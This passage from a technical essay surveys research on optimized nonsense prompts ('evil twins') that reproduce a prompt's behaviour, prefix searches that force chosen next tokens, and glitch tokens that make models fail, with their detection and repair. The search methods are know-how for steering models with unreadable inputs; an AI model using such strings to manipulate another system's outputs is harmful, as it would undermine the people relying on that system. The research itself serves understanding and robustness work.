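A real model has too many possible replies to sum over, so Melamed and colleagues draw 100 replies to the original prompt and average the difference in their log probability under the two prompts. The log probabilities under the original prompt are the same whichever string is tested, so the string with the lowest divergence is also the one with the lowest loss on those replies. The divergence is therefore the string's height above the original prompt in the prompt landscape. It is summed over the whole reply, so a divergence of 4 on a reply of 100 tokens adds only 0.04 to the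 average loss per token.

### Nonsense against GPT-4's guesses

They tried this on 100 requests from Alpaca, using Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the 100 replies to each request and had it write a prompt that could have produced them. The search started either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from GPT-4's prompt (a warm start). The numbers in brackets are KL divergences.

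| Original | GPT-4's suggestion | Evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Give 5 examples of common family values. | Can you share examples of widely accepted family values? (9.0) | letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily (2.2, warm start) |
| How can cities become more eco-friendly? | Describe strategies for making a city more eco-friendly. (12.1) | EOnckueLiterIG waysCanimocity clean (9.7, cold start) |

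With a warm start, the string came closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion did for 92% of the requests. The search started from that suggestion and reduced the same quantity used for scoring, which makes the result less impressive. With a cold start, the figure was 54%, so nonsense strings found from scratch did about as well as GPT-4's fluent guesses.

The search doesn't always succeed. The best warm-start string for "I started eating healthier" still had a divergence of about 24. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran the search on 1,200 prompts in each of 17 small open models and kept strings with a divergence of at most 10. That left between 532 and 1,156 strings per model.

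Steering the 2023 search toward readable strings with a penalty for improbable text made its results worse. The penalized strings lost to the unrestricted ones 70% of the time, though they still beat GPT-4's suggestions 81% of the time. Limiting the search to tokens found in ordinary English text, which removed almost half of the vocabulary, made no significant difference, so the foreign fragments and odd symbols in many twins are apparently not essential.

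### Do the strings work in other models?

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's warm-start strings to other models, and GPT-4 judged how well each reply answered the original request.

| Model | Answered faithfully | Answered in part | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
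| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Gemini did slightly better than the model the strings came from. However, many of these strings keep readable words from GPT-4's suggestion, and a capable model might guess the request from "Five examples" and "family values", as a person would. Measuring how much the nonsense contributes would require testing the readable words alone and testing strings from a cold start.

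A stricter test used cold starts and measured the KL divergence on seven sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same text in the same order. Strings found on the model with 70 million weights had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the model with 6.9 billion. Strings found on the larger model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smaller one. Melamed and colleagues conclude that strings carry over very well from large models to small ones and less well in the other direction.

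The asymmetry mostly disappears if one compares borrowed strings with strings found on the receiving model. Borrowed strings had 1.44 times the divergence of the model's own strings on the large model and 1.35 times on the small model, so a string loses a similar share of its precision in either direction. The published figures don't include the divergence of an unrelated prompt, which is needed to tell how much of the effect survives.

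### Which tokens matter

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed such strings. They gave Pythia-6.9B passages from Wikipedia, recorded its continuations under greedy decoding, and searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. One passage ends by introducing a quotation from a film critic, and the model continues, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The matching string contains "pulls", "Ryan" and "critics", and also ends with an opening quotation mark.

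They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same, then tried the 10,000 most common tokens in each remaining place. The tokens turned out to have different roles:

- The last token was almost never dispensable. Together with the first token of the continuation, it usually formed a pair about as common as those in ordinary text, whereas most neighbouring pairs inside the strings never occurred in the training data.
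- About a fifth of the tokens had no effect. They are probably there because the search had to fill ten places.
- Fillers had to be present, but many unrelated tokens worked equally well.
- Keywords had few substitutes, and these were usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

Half of the remaining tokens had 15 substitutes or fewer, but some filler tokens had so many that the average was 303. The tokens that looked important to the researchers had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly read these strings. Some edits also had a sensible effect. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

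Melamed and colleagues (2025) removed each token in turn and measured the KL divergence from the complete string. One token typically mattered far more than the rest. In models without chat training, it was most often a punctuation mark, usually at the end, while in chat models it was most often a noun. Chat models probably differ because chat software adds fixed tokens after the user's text, so the string's last token is no longer the last one the model reads.

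### Are the strings unusually fragile?

In the 2023 experiments, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's behaviour more for twins than for the originals. They found that most tokens in the twins mattered, although they had expected that only a few keywords would.

In Pythia, shuffling the tokens affected the original prompt more than its twin in all 100 pairs, at all seven model sizes. In Mistral, it affected the original more in only 25% of pairs, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference.

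Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling removed almost all of the effect of both kinds of prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same continuation, the strings scored 0.03 and the shortened natural prompts 0.02. The two studies of Pythia don't conflict, because they measure different things. Shuffling a twin can change the probabilities less than shuffling a sentence does, but still enough to make greedy decoding produce a very different continuation.

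Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran the deletion test on natural prompts. On average, they could remove 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, and what remained often read like a telegram. As with the unreadable strings, the last token was the hardest to remove, and the other tokens included both keywords and fillers.

This suggests that the twins are sensitive to replacement because they contain little redundancy. Ordinary language is redundant, so the model can recover from the loss of a word. The search fills only a few token positions, and nothing in it favors repeating information, so each token is more likely to be needed. A fair test of fragility would compare the twins with natural prompts already cut down to their essential words.

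### Forcing the next token

A low-loss string would be hard to find if very few existed. Falcon-7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ ten-token strings. Under greedy decoding each string leads to a single next token, so an average of about 2 × 10⁴³ strings lead to each token, though some tokens may have none.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for these strings using Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They took short excerpts from Wikipedia and looked for a sequence of up to ten tokens that, when placed before an excerpt, would make a chosen token the most probable continuation.

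| Chosen next token | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The one that really follows in Wikipedia | at least 97% |
| Any of the model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85% |
| Drawn evenly from the most to the least likely (Falcon-7B) | 46% |

The 97% figure is the weakest evidence, because a good model already gives the true next token a high probability. The 46% figure is more surprising, since the model had given most of those targets an extremely low probability. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely next token after four or fewer tokens were added to the prompt. Among the targets that the search reached, the number of added tokens needed hardly depended on how unlikely the target had been.

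These rates are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no string exists. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are unreachable, though only for a single attention layer. The layer's output combines contributions from the added tokens and the fixed text. Part of the fixed text's contribution may point away from the desired output. If that part is larger than kγ, no set of k added tokens can cancel it. Here γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the embeddings. The limit loosens as k grows.

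The results make it plausible that there are many low-loss strings. But forcing one token is much easier than acting as a twin, which has to make the model assign roughly the right probabilities to entire replies.

### Different hidden states, similar replies

One might expect a model to turn a prompt and its twin into the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and they show that the step from a prompt to its last hidden state has this property. The proof has three parts:

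1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a function of the model's weights. The function is built from smooth operations, which makes it analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts.
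3. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide, and training by gradient descent can't squeeze the possible weights onto the thin set.

They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Given the hidden states at every position, their algorithm recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tried in GPT-2, while Wen and colleagues' gradient search recovered none. We would expect the search to fail if many strings can work in place of the original, but it may have failed for other reasons.

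The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 3,900-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share a hidden state. Such matches are so rare that a random test would never find one.

The result also depends on the input being real text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that if arbitrary inputs are allowed, an input that reproduces a model's output may look nothing like the original input. Soft prompts had already shown how much freedom arbitrary embeddings give.

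Injectivity only rules out a distance of exactly zero between the hidden states of two different prompts. As in the earlier example of reworded prompts, two hidden states can be far apart and still give almost the same output if they differ in a direction that barely affects it. The hidden states then still contain the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but that information has little effect on the next token.

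The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues found this combination in real models. Simple classifiers trained on the last token's hidden state could tell twins from natural prompts with high accuracy, even from a few of its entries. The same classifiers did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The second result is odd if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should be easy to recognise, so it is unclear exactly what the classifiers detected.

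They also converted the hidden states after each layer into next-token probabilities. In chat models, a prompt and its twin gave similar predictions in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The early similarity may only reflect the fixed tokens at the end of a chat prompt, but the late convergence also appeared in models without chat training. Setting the most distinctive entries of the hidden state to zero usually affected twins no more than natural prompts, so the twins don't seem to depend on a special part of it.

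### Learnt associations or accidents

The strings might work because they use associations that the model learnt. For example, the words "family values" make text about families more likely, whatever surrounds them. Alternatively, the strings might work by accident, because training adjusts a model's responses to text that people write but leaves its responses to nonsense largely unconstrained. A long enough search could then find nonsense that happens to produce the right reply.

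If an unreadable string works because of associations the model learnt, it should also work on other models trained on similar text, and related words should be able to replace its keywords. If it works by accident, it should fail on a separately trained model, and small edits to it should have unpredictable effects.

The keywords and their substitutes support the view that these strings work through learnt associations rather than accidents, as does the similar behaviour of shortened natural prompts. The success of Vicuna's strings in Gemini and GPT-4 also supports this view, to the extent that it isn't just due to the readable words. Transfer between sizes of Pythia is weaker evidence, because models with the same design and training data could share some of their accidents.

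Other findings fit better with the idea that these strings work by accident. If the strings in Bhargava and colleagues' experiment had worked through ordinary associations, the least likely tokens should have needed longer strings to produce them, but they didn't. The 2025 study also found that twins contain more tokens that are rare in the training data, which the model has had less practice with. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search over the whole vocabulary would pick many of them anyway. The 2023 search also did just as well without the oddest tokens.

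Both explanations could be partly right. Keywords could set the topic through learnt associations, while the other tokens adjust the probabilities in ways specific to one model. Other models would then often answer the right question, as Gemini did, but the match, measured by KL divergence, would be worse, as it was between sizes of Pythia. One could test this by replacing the other tokens in a cold-start string with alternatives that work equally well in the original model, then measuring the KL divergence in a separately trained model. If these tokens rely on quirks of the original model, strings that work equally well there should have widely different divergences in the second model.

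## Tokens the model hardly saw in training

The unreadable strings found by gradient search are mostly ordinary tokens in an unusual order. A single token can also make a model behave strangely, without any search, if the token hardly ever appeared in the training text. Such tokens are called glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found such tokens by accident. While developing a way to generate prompts, they clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of the token). Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

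### Failing to repeat a word

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, using greedy decoding. It failed to repeat a few thousand of them. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 to copy, and it failed on 374. About 241 were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so produced much stranger results.

ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 sometimes replied that it couldn't hear the user, spelled out unrelated letters or insulted them. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", GPT-3 answered "You are a banana" about half the time and "You are not a robot" the other half. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally likely, so rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

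### Two different bodies of text

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A string that is very common in the text used to build the tokeniser therefore gets its own token, whether or not it is useful.

Readers commenting on the post *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. Some have posted tens of thousands of comments or more. The readers suggest that the tokeniser's text included these comments and that OpenAI later filtered them out of the model's training text. They inferred this from public evidence, but it fits the strings well.

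Such a mismatch affects the token in two ways:

- **As input.** The loss depends on a token's embedding only when the token is in the input. If it never is, the slope is always zero and the embedding keeps its random starting value. With weight decay, it shrinks towards zero instead.
- **As output.** By contrast, every token's score affects the loss at every position. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the right one. For a token that is never right, the slope is always positive, so training keeps pushing the score down.

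The model therefore never learns what the token means, but it does learn not to write it. Repeating the token requires both.

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning that a token's input and output embeddings are the same list of numbers. Training the output embedding therefore changes the input embedding too. This may explain why the strange tokens were close to the average embedding in GPT-J, whose embeddings are untied, but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2, whose embeddings are tied.

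### An input that later layers never learnt to handle

An invented example shows how an untrained embedding affects the rest of the network. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the second is positive for every trained token. The model divides each embedding by its root mean square before passing it to a later layer. A rectified unit in that layer outputs −5 times the second number when that number is negative, and zero otherwise.

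| Token | Embedding | After division | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.85, 1.13) | 0 |
| Untrained | (0.003, −0.004) | (0.85, −1.13) | 5.7 |

The untrained embedding is 200 times smaller than the trained one, but dividing each by its own size makes them equally large, so random noise becomes as strong as a learned signal. The unit's output was always zero during training, so the loss never corrected the weights that multiply it. Those weights still have arbitrary values. For the untrained token, the unit outputs 5.7, and the network multiplies that output by these arbitrary weights.

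Real networks are more complicated, but measurements of their internal states suggest the same conclusion. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises research on a detector called GlitchProber. That research found that glitch tokens produce attention patterns and middle-layer activity markedly different from those of ordinary tokens.

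### Detecting them from the weights

If this account is right, under-trained tokens should be identifiable from their embeddings. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this on 24 open models. For models with untied embeddings, they ranked tokens by the length of their input embeddings, since weight decay or a small starting value should leave the embeddings of untrained tokens short.

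For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo used the output embeddings. Training pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in roughly the same direction, so they should resemble one another. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, then ranked every token by 1 minus the cosine between its embedding and that average.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that repeat a string so often that a normal token would become a very likely continuation. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

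They could check the ranking itself on OLMo, whose training data is public. Embedding length and the other indicators closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed. The ranking, which was computed without running the model on any text, had placed 175 of these (92%) in its top 2%.

The table gives some of their results:

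| Model | Source of the tokeniser | Confirmed / tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | own | 67 / 999 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | own, built on its training data | 10 / 993 | 1% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 | 18% |
| Llama-3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 / 5,117 | 62% |
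| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 800 / 5,117 | 16% |

Typically, 5% to 50% of the tested tokens failed, or about 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. The best evidence for the mismatch comes from GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokeniser but were trained on different text. OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-NeoX. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The smaller of the two Gemma models has four times as many confirmed tokens as the larger, so the vocabulary isn't the only factor.

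Many under-trained tokens are left over from the merging process. To build " TheNitromeFan", the tokeniser first had to create " TheNitrome", which almost never occurs alone. Others are rare foreign words, usernames, or bytes that valid text never contains. In StarCoder2, a programming model with public tokeniser data, several under-trained tokens each came from a single document. For example, "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a group of Swiss German dialects, came from a list of solutions to a word game.

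Land and Bartolo also tried suspicious strings on closed models. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them. GPT-4o had a new tokeniser and new problem tokens, some apparently taken from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 mishandled some strings, but none they tried affected the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokeniser.

### Newer models

The problem has persisted through several generations of models. OpenAI's open model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, extended from GPT-4o's tokeniser, according to the *gpt-oss* documentation. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the open model's embeddings to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5, whose weights are not public. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two words are related in meaning, so the token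 had probably received some training, but too little for the model to copy it.

Finke found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, as expected for unused tokens. But many phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had unusually long embeddings. GPT-5 could translate some of these phrases reliably and others not at all. A reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, so length alone can't show what a model was trained on. Length therefore seems useful for finding tokens that never appeared in training, but less reliable for finding those that appeared a few times.

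In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including versions of Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. A token failed if the model couldn't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed. Between 15% and 29% of the failures involved counting alone, and models often miscount the characters of familiar words too. The test is much broader than earlier ones, so these results don't show that the problem has grown since 2024. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite only a bug report and a forum post.

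### Repairing the token

Tang and colleagues first tried removing the merges that create glitch tokens, so that the tokeniser would leave these strings in smaller pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones. Qwen3.8 shows how normal tokens can break. Its tokeniser builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so removing the merge that creates "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

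Their own method doesn't change the tokeniser and replaces a glitch token only when it appears in the final input. For each glitch token, it lists sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text, tests the most promising, and stores the best. Across the ten models, the method repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average. It can't break normal tokens because it never replaces them. About 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens had no alternative spelling, mainly because they were very short.

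The repair is also evidence about the cause, because it changes only the embeddings that enter the first layer and leaves the text and the model's weights the same. An older method that rewrites only the glitch tokens' embeddings repaired 58%. Most of the fault therefore lies in the embedding, as the theory predicts.

Performance on practical tasks improved less. Average accuracy across five models rose from 45% to 68% on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to tokens, since a model may lack information about a rare name however the tokeniser splits it.

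### The seahorse emoji

A glitch token is in the vocabulary although the model has learnt almost nothing about it. The reverse happens with the seahorse emoji, which does not exist and so has no token or combination of tokens to stand for it. In 2025, users noticed that GPT-5, Claude and other models answered firmly that the emoji existed. When asked to show it, ChatGPT gave erratic answers.

Theia Vogel examined this by converting the hidden states in a model's middle layers into token predictions, as Melamed and colleagues did with twins. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation in which the model builds a final hidden state that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji". This would work for an emoji that exists, because the output layer scores each token by multiplying its output embedding with the hidden state.

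Suppose the three entries of a hidden state stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the model produces (1, 1, 2):

| Token | Output embedding | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 16% |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | – |

The missing emoji would have scored highest if it had been available. Without it, two wrong emoji are tied for the highest score in the output layer. The model then reads the wrong emoji as part of its own text, which may be why it goes on to correct itself and try again.

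The output layer explains why the wrong symbol appears, but not why models expect a seahorse emoji to exist. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that they may have learnt this from the many people who wrongly remember one. They may also have generalised from the other sea animals that do have emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. The model would need training examples showing that the emoji doesn't exist, because splitting text differently wouldn't correct the mistake.

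### Why this isn't a sharp landscape

In a sharp landscape, a small change can make a working model fail, but glitch tokens cause failures because the model never learned to handle them. Researchers can predict many of these failures without a search, before running the model, by listing the tokens with the shortest embeddings.

Changing the input embedding of a token that never appears in the training text has no effect on the training loss. In Llama-3 8B, each such token adds 4,096 directions along which the loss is flat. The loss on a prompt that contains the token can still be very high, but that loss is computed on different text and has a different landscape.

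For the same reason, a developer can prevent the problem without changing how the model is optimised. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokeniser on text that resembles the model's training data, and preparing text the same way for the tokeniser, training and use. They also suggest training a small model first and checking its embeddings for tokens it hardly saw in training, while the vocabulary is still easy to change.
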